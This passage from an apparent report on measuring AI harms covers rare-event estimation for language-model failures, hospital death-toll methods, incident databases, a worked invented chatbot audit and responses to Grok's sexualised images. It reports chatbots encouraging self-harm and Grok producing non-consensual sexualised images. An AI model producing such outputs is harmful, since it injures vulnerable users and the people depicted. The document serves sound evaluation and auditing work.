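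Long answers make the problem worse, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens (words or parts of words). If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000.

### Savings and errors in the 2026 studies

Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct runs per query. This is a weak test for the rarest failures, because at a probability of one in 10,000 the direct runs would contain only about one harmful answer.

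For a more reliable check, Yang and colleagues mostly studied harmless events whose true probability they could calculate separately, such as a particular word appearing in a short text. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and events as rare as one in a billion. For single words with a probability below one in 10 million, their method needed on average less than 1/800 as much computation as direct sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such words in GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

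These savings disappear for more common events, because the auditor first has to train the modified model. The table covers ten-token texts in which three chosen words must appear in a fixed order. For both methods, 95% of the estimates had to fall within a factor of ten.

| Probability of the event | Reduction in samples | Total computation relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 12 times | 59 times as much |
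| 1 in 9,700 | 113 times | 2.4 times as much |
| 1 in 33,000 | 388 times | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 times | 0.03 times as much |

An auditor who wants to know about a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs should therefore simply run the original model more often.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than the modified one. They pause it at intervals, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the others. They adjust the answers' statistical weights each time, so the estimate stays correct on average even if they misjudge which answers are likely to fail.

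The measured gain was modest. For a failure with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version of the method needed roughly half as many samples as direct sampling. Its average over 40 runs came within 4% of the reference value, but the runs varied by more than the estimate itself. The close agreement was partly luck, because the reference value came from about a million direct samples with only 13 failures.

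Liu and colleagues report errors of 14% to 26% on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But these failures had probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, which are high enough to estimate by direct sampling. If each of the five runs used the full 1,024 samples, direct sampling with the same total number of samples would typically have had errors of about 7% to 28%.

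Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when an auditor later changes the definition of harm. In one experiment, they widened the definition until the true probability was more than six times as high, then reused the old samples. Importance sampling estimated less than half the new true probability, because its modified model had concentrated on the old kind of failure. Their method's errors were between 1% and 14%. The two counts of Grok's images differed mainly in their definition of "sexualised", so an auditor has good reason to want reusable samples.

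A related approach, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{level }1) \times P(\text{level }2 \mid \text{level }1) \times \dots \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{last level})$$

A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this splitting method to very small models and events with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Some earlier methods often found no examples and so estimated the probability as zero. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the strongest earlier method on two of three models and about as well on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily,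 that earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor should therefore decide whether overestimating or underestimating is worse before choosing a method.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) suggest feeding accurate estimates for single prompts into the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues. The result would be subject to the errors of both methods. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues tested only how often a small story-writing model produces text that is hard to read, so their experiments don't show how well the combination would work for harmful outputs.

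### From a probability to a total

All these methods estimate the probability of an output given a query, or the highest such probability in a set of queries. An estimate of total harm needs two more numbers for each query $x$:

$$\text{expected harm} = N\sum_x w_x\, p_x\, c_x$$

Here $N$ is the number of real queries, $w_x$ is the share of them that are $x$, $p_x$ is the probability that $x$ produces the unwanted output, and $c_x$ is the probability that this output leads to harm. Importance sampling and splitting can estimate $p_x$, but not $w_x$ or $c_x$.

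How often people send a query can matter more than its probability of failure. If a model fails on 28% of attempts at a query people send ten times a month, it produces about three bad outputs a month. If it fails once in a million attempts at a query people send 100 million times a month, it produces 100. The forecast for the worst query would concern the first, although the second produces most of the bad outputs.

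The exact wording of a request matters too. When Angell and colleagues had harmful requests reworded without any attempt at trickery, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most effective of 25 versions. An auditor who measures one wording precisely may still know little about how the model responds when members of the public ask the same question in their own words.

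Angell and colleagues also used some of these rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest, and they report good agreement. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so the test set probably included about seven versions of nearly every request used to make the prediction. This repeats the clustering problem and makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

For some dangers, developers need to know the probability of getting even one bad output, rather than the total number, because a single usable answer about a weapon, for example, could cause a disaster. Jones and colleagues also forecast this probability and found that it can be high even when each query rarely fails, because small chances add up over many attempts, as they do in red-teaming.

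A developer could take queries from the real conversations it already uses for deployment simulation and measure the probability of failure for each. That would supply both $w_x$ and $p_x$ for recent use. Angell and colleagues leave ordinary queries to future work because the chance of failure on a typical safe prompt was too small to check against direct sampling. Their method also requires the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial systems usually lack.

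Neither approach would supply $c_x$. The unwanted output that Jones and colleagues studied was often a single sentence or keyword, and its probability gives no information about what people do with the output.

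## Harms that the records do not show

Most of the objections to the 1999 totals would lower them. The defenders' best argument is that the totals were too low to begin with, because reviewers can count only the harm that someone wrote down. Leape gave three reasons for thinking so in July 2000. In 2013 he said that members of the committee had known at the time that their estimate was low, according to Scientific American's *How Many Die from Medical Mistakes in U.S. Hospitals?*

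### Leape's three reasons

Leape's first reason was that the files were incomplete, because staff conceal some errors and never notice others. Autopsy studies had found potentially fatal misdiagnoses in 20% to 40% of cases, and a doctor who doesn't know about a misdiagnosis can't record it. Leape thought it unlikely that reviewers had found injuries that didn't exist, so he regarded the count from any record review as a lower bound. He added that the New York team had learned of another 6% of hospital-caused injuries after the patients went home, and had left them out of its count.

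The records do have gaps, but the 6% is a poor measure of them because the New York team had already made up for them by counting injuries from earlier care. If an operation in March injures a patient who returns to hospital in May, the injury is counted with the May stay, and adding it to the March stay would count it twice. The missing injuries are those that never brought the patient back to hospital, including those of people who died at home.

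Leape's second reason was that neither study measured injuries from care outside hospitals, where more than half of surgical procedures took place. Those injuries add to the total toll of medical care, but they don't make the committee's figure too low, because that figure was only for deaths in hospitals.

His third reason was that researchers who follow patients during their care almost always find more errors and injuries. The Institute of Medicine committee cited two studies that used patients' files along with other sources, such as staff reports. In one, 36% of 815 patients on a university hospital's general medical service had an illness caused by their care, and that illness contributed to the deaths of about 2% of the patients. In the other, which covered two intensive care units and a surgical unit, 45.8% of 1,047 patients had an adverse event, and 17.7% had a serious one.

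Neither rate can replace the New York rate. Applying the first study's 2% to 33.6 million admissions gives 672,000 deaths, or nearly nine in ten of all US hospital deaths. Either the study's 815 patients were much sicker than average or the researchers had a loose standard for what contributed to a death. The second study defined an adverse event as an inappropriate decision made when a better one was available, so its rate counts errors rather than injuries.

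### What staff report

The committee also cited evidence on voluntary reporting. In five units of one hospital, staff filed reports on only 3 of 54 patients injured by drugs. Researchers studying 36,653 patients identified 731 such injuries, of which doctors, pharmacists and nurses had reported 92.

A hospital that received 100 reports would have had about 1,800 injuries if 5.6% of injuries were reported, and about 800 if 12.6% were. The 5.6% rate comes from only three reported cases, so the estimate of 1,800 could be anywhere from about 650 to 8,600.

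The New York reviewers read patients' files, not incident reports, so these studies don't show that the reviewers missed nine injuries in ten. In the larger study, a computer found most of the unreported injuries from signs such as an antidote order or a high drug level in the blood. A careful reader of the files could have found many of them too.

Incident reports also can't show how often things go wrong, as the committee noted. Over 21 months, 324 Australian family doctors volunteered reports of 805 incidents. The reports indicate what kinds of things go wrong, but nobody knows how many patients were at risk, which is needed to calculate a rate.

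### More injuries, but not more deaths

Bates and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, measured harm using wider definitions. Nurses searched the records of 2,809 randomly chosen admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, and physicians judged the possible cases. The patients were all adults, according to The Hospitalist. At least one adverse event occurred in 23.6% of admissions, more than six times the New York rate.

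Most of the extra events were not serious. About a third of the 978 events were at least serious, meaning that they needed substantial treatment or prolonged the patient's recovery. Preventable events occurred in 6.8% of admissions, and at least serious preventable events occurred in 1.0%. Bates and colleagues report seven deaths, one of them preventable. These must be only the deaths linked to adverse events, since about 50 or 60 of 2,809 hospital patients would normally die.

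An earlier review, *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008), fits the same pattern. It took medians across eight studies with 74,485 records. The last column below shows each result scaled to 33.6 million admissions.

| | Stays with an adverse event | Share of events that were fatal | Share preventable | Preventable deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
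| New York, 1984 | 3.7% | 13.6% | 58% | 98,000 |
| de Vries and colleagues, medians | 9.2% | 7.4% | 43.5% | 100,000 |
| Bates and colleagues, 2018 | 23.6% | 0.7% | 22.7% | 12,000 |

Multiplying medians is crude, and the last total is based on a single death, so its interval runs from about 300 to 67,000. But the table shows why a higher rate of injury is weak evidence for a higher death toll. One reason the committee gave for why its totals might be too low was that the original studies had counted only injuries above a certain level of harm. A death is always above that level, so lowering the level adds only injuries that patients survive.

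The Massachusetts data also count against the later totals. If 210,000 preventable deaths a year were right, Bates and colleagues should have found about 17 in their sample. They found one, or seven if every death linked to an adverse event is counted as preventable. Massachusetts hospitals may be safer than most, and care may have improved since 2007, but the gap is large.

### Do the errors cancel out?

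A record review can miss real deaths from error and also count deaths that error didn't cause. Both mistakes affect the total:

$$\text{true total} = \text{reported total} \times \frac{\text{share of counted deaths that error really caused}}{\text{share of real deaths from error that reviewers counted}}$$

The 1999 estimate of 98,000 deaths may include deaths that error did not cause and miss deaths that it did. These mistakes cancel out only if the share of counted deaths that error caused equals the share of error-caused deaths that reviewers counted. If the first share is 90% and the second is 50%, the total should be about 176,000. If the shares are reversed, it should be about 54,000. Evidence of missed deaths bears only on the second share, so it can't show that the total is too low unless the first share is also known.

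Leape wrote that his reviewers' mistakes may have "canceled out", but that this was unknown. Hindsight bias would push the estimate of deaths up. His argument for an undercount is mainly about injuries, but the disputed total counts deaths, which the reviewers were less likely to miss. In New York, a patient's death was enough to flag the file. The reviewers could still have overlooked a fatal misdiagnosis. Shojania has estimated that about 5% of US hospital deaths, or roughly 35,000 a year, involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome if it had been made.

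### How James doubled the total

James tried to put a number on the missing cases. He started from his base estimate of 210,000 deaths, doubled it for errors that the records or the search method had missed, and added 20,000 for undetected misdiagnoses:

$$(210{,}000 \times 2) + 20{,}000 = 440{,}000$$

The doubling relies mainly on a study of 998 patients in Massachusetts by Joel Weissman and colleagues. They found 11 serious preventable injuries in the patients' records. Interviews 6 to 12 months after discharge revealed 21 more, bringing the total to about three times what the records showed. James chose a factor of two and called it a minimum.

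The 21 extra cases were injuries such as wound infections, blood clots and damaged nerves, in patients who had survived them. James used the share of nonfatal injuries missing from records to estimate how many deaths were missing, but patients who died could not be interviewed. This is a bigger problem than sampling error, even though the numbers are small, because the interval for the factor runs from about 1.9 to 5.4.

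James may also have corrected for some of the same cases twice. Weissman and colleagues adapted their record review from the New York study. James's base estimate of 210,000 came from studies that used a newer search method, which he argued finds more injuries than the older one. His base estimate should therefore already include some of the cases that the older method missed.

James conceded that nobody could estimate the full total in a statistically rigorous way. His estimate equals about 60% of the 715,000 deaths in US hospitals in 2010, although some of the deaths it includes would have happened after discharge.

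Shojania and Dixon-Woods object more generally to adding up deaths across categories of error. According to them, critics of a high estimate often hear that it is probably about right because it leaves out misdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment. But one patient can suffer a late diagnosis, a drug error and a missed treatment, and "the patient can only die once." If each category has its own count of deaths, the sum can include the same patient three times.

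Two estimates based on rates of hospital-acquired conditions suggest how large this problem is. HealthGrades estimated 389,576 preventable deaths a year. The Leapfrog Group used a similar method but avoided double counting patients with several conditions, and it estimated 206,021. Leapfrog also used newer data and made other refinements, so double counting may explain only part of the difference.

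### What an AI audit leaves out

Chat logs leave out more harm than hospital files do, because they usually end before any harm occurs. If a chatbot tells someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, the log shows the advice but not whether the person followed it. A user who was badly hurt may never return to the conversation. Evidence of the injury is more likely to be in a hospital file, and the doctor may not know that a chatbot was involved.

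Auditors also can't read all of the logs. OpenAI's replay study, for example, left out temporary chats, business accounts and outside programs that use its models. If a share $u$ of the traffic is out of reach, the overall rate is

$$r = (1-u)\,r_{\text{seen}} + u\,r_{\text{unseen}}$$

Suppose an audit covers 60% of traffic and finds 10 harmful replies per 100,000. If the other 40% has half that rate, the overall rate is 8 per 100,000. If it has five times that rate, the overall rate is 26 per 100,000. Reading more of the visible conversations doesn't narrow this range. The auditor must either read at least a small sample of the excluded traffic or publish the total as an estimate for the visible part only.

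### Counting incidents in the news

Incident databases could in principle reveal harms that are missing from the logs, because they start from events in the world. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two best-known databases gather cases.

Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors group them into incidents. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a language model to sort clusters of articles from a news service. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm.

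The larger count is partly due to a different counting method. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count a death and a lawsuit that makes news a year later as two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor, and three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

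Other entries each cover many harms. The OECD counts *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* as one incident, though its summary refers to about 3 million images. That AI-generated summary also describes all of the images as non-consensual, which the original estimate did not establish.

In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged these two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and removed the duplicates. They counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They could compare 1,901 of these with the US securities filings of a company involved. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so the public record depends almost entirely on reports from outsiders.

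Those outsiders are few. Seven people or organisations had submitted more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and nearly all of the media reports are in English.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages at which a case can drop out. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. If half the cases pass each stage, only one in 64 reaches the database. The chance is much higher for sudden, shocking harms to English speakers and lower for slow harms such as unfair credit scoring.

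A count of incidents indicates little about scale, as the self-harm example shows. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, only six of them about individual people. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in the United States that year. Their estimate is probably much too high, because they applied OpenAI's failure rates on deliberately difficult conversations to ordinary ones. But even if it is 100 times too high, 40,000 such conversations took place.

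Trends in the count can mislead too. Matching entries in the database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but more chatbot use or more press interest could have caused the increase even if the chatbots had become safer.

### Legal duties to report

Reporting laws could make the record more complete, but the current ones are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems to national authorities, and those involving the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. The Act takes effect in stages, with the rules for general-purpose models coming before those for high-risk systems. California requires a few leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and New York will have a similar law from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that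 required reports specifically about AI. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so outsiders can't count them.

A legal duty also doesn't guarantee complete reporting. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that a quarter of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2018 suffered harm. Its follow-up report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), found that half of those events were missing from the hospitals' own systems, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. Severe events were no more likely to be recorded than temporary ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

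Hospitals had recorded 94 of the harmful events in the sample, and the law required them to report 15 of these to outside authorities. They reported five, according to the companion paper, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. About 6% of all the harmful events in the sample were reported outside the hospital.

### Estimating what both lists missed

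When two incomplete lists cover the same kind of harm, their overlap can indicate how many cases neither contains. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases and share $m$ of them, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

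Suppose hospitals identify 200 people harmed by a chatbot's medical advice, the company receives complaints from 150 such people, and 30 people are on both lists. The complaints include 30 of the hospitals' 200 cases, or 15%. If they also include 15% of all cases, the total is 150/0.15, or 1,000. The two lists include 320 different people, so about 680 are on neither. With an overlap of only 30 people, sampling error alone gives the estimated total a margin of about 30%.

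The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other, and that at least one list is equally likely to include every case. News-based databases break both assumptions. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and the press covers 100 of them. Two databases each pick up 60 of those 100, independently of each other, so they share about 36. The estimate is then

$$\hat N = \frac{60 \times 60}{36} = 100$$

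The calculation gives the number of incidents reported in the news and leaves out the other 900. A large overlap between the databases would make them look nearly complete, even though neither could have included the unreported cases.

Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the analyst in the chatbot example recognises only 18 of the 30 shared cases, perhaps because the lists leave out names, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,667.

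*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) covers 279,485 aviation accidents and incidents. It does not estimate how many events no authority recorded, because the global lists needed for comparison were already among its sources. That was the right decision, and the same reasoning applies to databases that draw on the same news stories.

Researchers can reduce the problem by modelling why lists overlap. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) groups incidents by features that affect several reporting channels at once, such as severity and weather. It estimates that official records include 62% to 81% of deaths but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, which suggests that incidents with fewer deaths are more likely to go unrecorded. Some dependence between the channels may remain after this adjustment.

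A random audit is a better second list because it selects cases by chance. Suppose a company's incident list has 400 cases, and a random audit of its conversations finds 50 harmful ones, five of which are already on the list. The list contains about 10% of such cases, so the total is about 4,000, with an interval from roughly 1,800 to 12,000. This estimate still covers only harms that a reader can recognise in the conversations. To include harms that appear later, the company would need a random sample of users who agree to follow-up interviews or to let researchers check their medical records.

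## A worked estimate for an AI service, and how to publish it

Every number in this example is invented. A chatbot service handles a billion conversations a month, and its developer wants to know how often the chatbot's medical advice makes someone's health worse. An AI judge reviews a random sample of 100,000 conversations and flags 60 in which a user seems to have got worse after following the advice. People read those 60 and confirm 30. They also read 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find no cases. A panel of doctors estimates that between 10% and 50% of the users in the confirmed cases would have stayed well without the advice.

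### From 60 flags to a total

Each conversation in the sample stands for 10,000 in the month.

| Step | In the sample | In a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI judge | 60 | 600,000 |
| Confirmed by people | 30 | 300,000 |
| Confirmed, with sampling error | 20 to 43 | 200,000 to 430,000 |
| Missed by the judge | 0 to 150 | 0 to 1.5 million |
| Confirmed plus missed | 30 to 180 | 300,000 to 1.8 million |
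| Attributable to the chatbot | 3 to 90 | 30,000 to 900,000 |

A developer who scaled up the judge's flags would report 600,000 cases, twice the confirmed figure. Cases the judge missed are a larger problem and easier to overlook. When a check of 2,000 unflagged conversations finds no cases, the rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.15% by the rule of three, five times the confirmed rate of 0.03%. Almost 100,000 conversations went unflagged, so the judge may have missed up to 150 cases and caught as few as one in six.

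The last row's lower end is 10% of 300,000, and its upper end is 50% of 1.8 million. Including the sampling error in the 30 confirmed cases would widen the range slightly, to between 20,000 and 960,000.

### Combining the uncertainties

Multiplying the extremes gives a range that is too wide, because it assumes that every factor is at its lowest or its highest at the same time. A simulation avoids this. The total is

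$$T = N\,(r_c + r_m)\,a$$

where $N$ is a billion conversations, $r_c$ is the rate of cases that the judge flags and people confirm, $r_m$ is the rate of cases that the judge misses, and $a$ is the attributable share. The developer then does the following on a computer.

1. Draw a value for $r_c$ from a gamma distribution with shape 30.5, divided by 100,000. This spreads the rate about as widely as the sampling interval.
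2. Draw a value for $r_m$ from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 in 2,000. This gives a 5% chance to rates above 0.15%, in line with the rule of three.
3. Draw a value for $a$ between 10% and 50%, with every value equally likely.
4. Calculate $T$, repeat the whole process 100,000 times and sort the results.

The median result is about 190,000, and 95% of the results lie between about 50,000 and 750,000. The developer can find out which factor matters most by holding each one constant in turn and rerunning the simulation.

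| Factor treated as known | 95% range for the total | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 to 750,000 | 15 |
| Rate of confirmed cases (0.03%) | 50,000 to 750,000 | 15 |
| Attributable share (30%) | 90,000 to 650,000 | 7 |
| Rate of missed cases (zero) | 30,000 to 170,000 | 6 |

Missed cases add the most uncertainty to the estimate, followed closely by attribution. Most published intervals include only the sampling error in the confirmed cases, which adds almost none.

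The simulation is less objective than it looks because its result depends on a starting assumption about missed cases. The second step assumes an average of 500,000 missed cases a month, although nobody has found one. Including them raises the middle result to 190,000, compared with 90,000 for 30% of the confirmed cases alone. Statisticians often use a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near zero. With that assumption for $r_m$, the middle result falls to about 130,000 and the top of the range to about 530,000. Nobody can tell from 2,000 clean conversations which assumption is better, so the developer has to publish the choice along with the range.

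The simulation also draws the three factors independently. If the judge tends to miss mild or ambiguous cases, and the chatbot is less often to blame for those, the high totals are less likely than the simulation suggests.

### Where to spend the next hour

The easiest improvement is to run the judge on another 300,000 conversations. It would flag about 180 more, which a reviewer reading 60 an hour could get through in three hours. This would halve the sampling error but hardly change the final range.

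Reading more unflagged conversations works much better but takes far longer. Another 8,000 would take reviewers more than 130 hours. If they still found nothing, the upper limit on the rate of missed cases would fall from 0.15% to 0.03%, and the simulated range would narrow to about 40,000 to 260,000. A single missed case among the 10,000 conversations would suggest another 100,000 cases a month.

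The next hour or two would be better spent testing the judge on cases the developer already knows about. If users' complaints supply 100 conversations in which people have confirmed the same kind of harm, and the judge flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is about 80%, with an interval from 71% to 87%. Dividing 300,000 by 80% gives 375,000 cases before attribution, instead of anything up to 1.8 million.

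This shortcut depends on the known cases resembling the unknown ones. Users probably complain about the most obvious failures, which the judge is also most likely to catch, so 80% may be too high. The test is still worth doing first, because if the judge misses half of the obvious cases, the developer should fix the judge before paying anyone to read 8,000 conversations.

Once the developer knows roughly how many cases the judge misses, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the attributable share. Reading more conversations won't reduce that uncertainty. To reduce it, the developer would need to follow up with users or compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

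### What a published total should state

*Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016) gives epidemiologists a standard for this kind of estimate, an 18-item checklist known as GATHER. In 2014, the World Health Organization convened the group that wrote it, after years in which rival estimates of the same disease had confused their users. Readers often couldn't tell whether a new figure reflected a change in people's health or in method.

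Several items would have exposed the problems with the hospital totals. Item 10 requires every step of the analysis, including the formulas, and the 1999 committee could not have met it without showing how it got 44,000. Item 16 requires a numerical measure of uncertainty. Item 13 requires researchers to state which sources of uncertainty they included and which they left out. This is probably the most useful item for AI audits, because an interval that reflects only sampling error can be misleadingly narrow. Stevens and colleagues also say that any way of combining sources relies on a model. By that standard, even the simple average behind Makary and Daniel's 251,454 deaths needed a justification.

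GATHER is meant for estimates that combine several sources to describe several populations, so a single audit of one chatbot falls outside its scope. It suggests that other researchers may still find it useful, and it says that anyone who produces estimates for policy should document all the data and methods. It also warns that a study can follow the checklist and still be poor, though an informed reader will have enough information to judge it.

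Recent guidance on AI evaluations covers parts of the same ground. Lee and colleagues (2025) and Arawjo (2026) explain how to correct an AI judge's errors and report an honest interval, and Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) set out when two attack success rates are comparable. All three deal with measurements on a set of test items, so a developer who wants to publish a total for a whole service needs something closer to GATHER. Adapted to an AI audit, the essential items are:

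1. the harm, the unit, the service and the dates that the total covers;
2. how the auditors drew the sample, and which conversations they could not read;
3. the raw count at every step, including how many unflagged conversations people checked;
4. who judged the cases, under what instructions, and how often they agreed;
5. the share of cases attributed to the system, and the evidence for that share;
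6. the full calculation, with a source for each input;
7. a range, with a list of the uncertainties that it includes and those that it omits;
8. who paid for the work, and why the total differs from any earlier one.

For the invented audit, most of this fits into a short statement:

> We estimate that our chatbot's medical advice made the user's health worse in 50,000 to 750,000 of June's billion conversations. Our AI judge flagged 60 of 100,000 random conversations, and reviewers confirmed 30. They found no cases in a sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations, but the judge could still have missed five times as many cases as we confirmed. Doctors estimated that the advice caused the harm in 10% to 50% of cases, but we have not tested that estimate. The range does not account for reviewers' mistakes or for harm that users never mentioned to the chatbot.

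The developer should also round the numbers. The Decoder reproduced the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images from Grok, but "about 3 million" would have been just as informative.

GATHER's item 8, which asks for all the input data, is harder for an AI company to meet because it can't publish private conversations. For data that can't be shared, the checklist asks for a contact who holds it. A company may also refuse to share any data with an outside auditor. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, X rejected a request in June 2025 from the research group AlgorithmWatch, which wanted data to detect accounts that promote "nudify" tools. The group had applied under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives qualified researchers a right to such data. The European Commission fined X 120 million euros later that year, partly for failing to give researchers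 access to public data. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had collected data from X for an earlier study. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Conger and colleagues.

### The argument over publishing doubtful totals

The 1999 committee published almost none of this information, but its report still got results. There were the hearings and the presidential order within two weeks, and Richardson, Bisgard and Bristow (2000) also describe near-saturation media coverage and a poll in which 51% of Americans had followed it closely. By February 2000 the president had endorsed virtually all of the committee's recommendations. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the death toll alone, but even Shojania and Dixon-Woods, who attacked the later totals, call it an important reason the report received so much attention.

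Brennan (2000), whose own data the committee had used, thought the attention might backfire, and the subtitle of his *The Institute of Medicine report on medical errors* asked whether the report could do harm. He pointed out that the same two studies could suggest hospitals were becoming safer, because the later one found fewer deaths. He also worried about the resulting demand for public reporting of errors, given how readily American patients and their lawyers sued, and noted that the public and politicians wanted safer systems but were unwilling to pay for them. Only the first of these objections concerns whether the number was right, since an accurate toll could have produced the same demand for public reporting.

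Leape defended the estimate for years but complained in 2001 that its "shocking figures" had drawn attention away from the report's main message that injuries come from faulty systems, not faulty doctors and nurses. Many physicians took the total as an accusation, and he thought some of them then tried to lower the estimate instead of preventing injuries. "We do not make hospitals safer by counting bodies," he wrote. Yet Leape's *Five Years After to Err is Human* credited the report with having "changed the conversation" towards changing systems and with motivating hospitals to adopt safer practices, although progress had been slow. So the message did get through, and the figures may have helped.

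Shojania and Dixon-Woods accept that passion, and perhaps a shocking number, can help to start a neglected field. They object that after 16 years of work on safety, other researchers were announcing a toll several times larger than the original, and nobody could tell whether care had improved. Clinicians who know from daily experience that errors don't cause a third of hospital deaths may stop listening to people who claim they do. A focus on deaths also draws money away from harms that rarely kill, such as painful pressure ulcers and most drug errors. If one group of campaigners keeps widening its definition to raise its total, others will do the same for their own causes.

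Leape and his critics disagree about what a total is for. A hospital can stop storing two drugs with similar labels on the same shelf without knowing the total, and Leape is right about decisions like that. But a health ministry dividing its budget between patient safety and road safety needs to know roughly how large each problem is, and a total that is wrong by a factor of ten could lead it to misallocate the money. The committee invited that comparison when it set its estimate beside road deaths.

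The complaint about measuring progress is fair for the hospital totals, because each new one came from a different method, but it doesn't apply to every uncertain total. Suppose the developer in the invented audit improves the chatbot, repeats the audit on another 100,000 conversations and confirms 15 cases instead of 30. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. If the judge misses the same share of cases as before, and the attributable share hasn't changed, harm has roughly halved, whether it started at 50,000 a month or 750,000. The comparison isn't valid if the developer changes the definition or the judge between audits, or if the new chatbot fails in ways the judge is worse at detecting.

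Withholding a doubtful number also has drawbacks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, studied the three annual risk reports that X had filed under the Act. None assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item". Nobody can compare "low" with a later count or tell from it whether the risk has doubled. A published range, even one as wide as the invented audit's, would at least have given regulators figures to challenge.

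### What governments did with the Grok totals

The two estimates of Grok's sexualised images, 1.8 million and 3 million, appeared on 22 January 2026. By then several governments had acted. According to Fortune (2026), Indonesia temporarily restricted access to Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It cited "deeply concerning reports" but gave no total. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in the same week as Ofcom and sent xAI a cease and desist letter on 16 January (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

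The figure Bonta's office used was a share of a sample. As quoted in Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes*, his office cited a report that more than half of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing. (The Center's sample was a different one of the same size.) The office could use that share to show that the problem was common without extrapolating to a total.

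The day after the totals appeared, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter, and their offices announced it with very different figures. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026) quoted the newspaper's figure of 4.4 million images, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cited an analysis that had found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a single day, or roughly 160,000 in all. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* referred to "tens of thousands" of exploitative images.

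These figures don't all measure the same thing, since the last seems to mean images of real people made without their consent. Still, the largest is at least 18 times the smallest, and all three offices had signed the same letter. They wanted xAI to stop Grok from making such images, remove the existing ones and let users control whether Grok could edit their content. They would have made the same demands if the true total had been 100,000.

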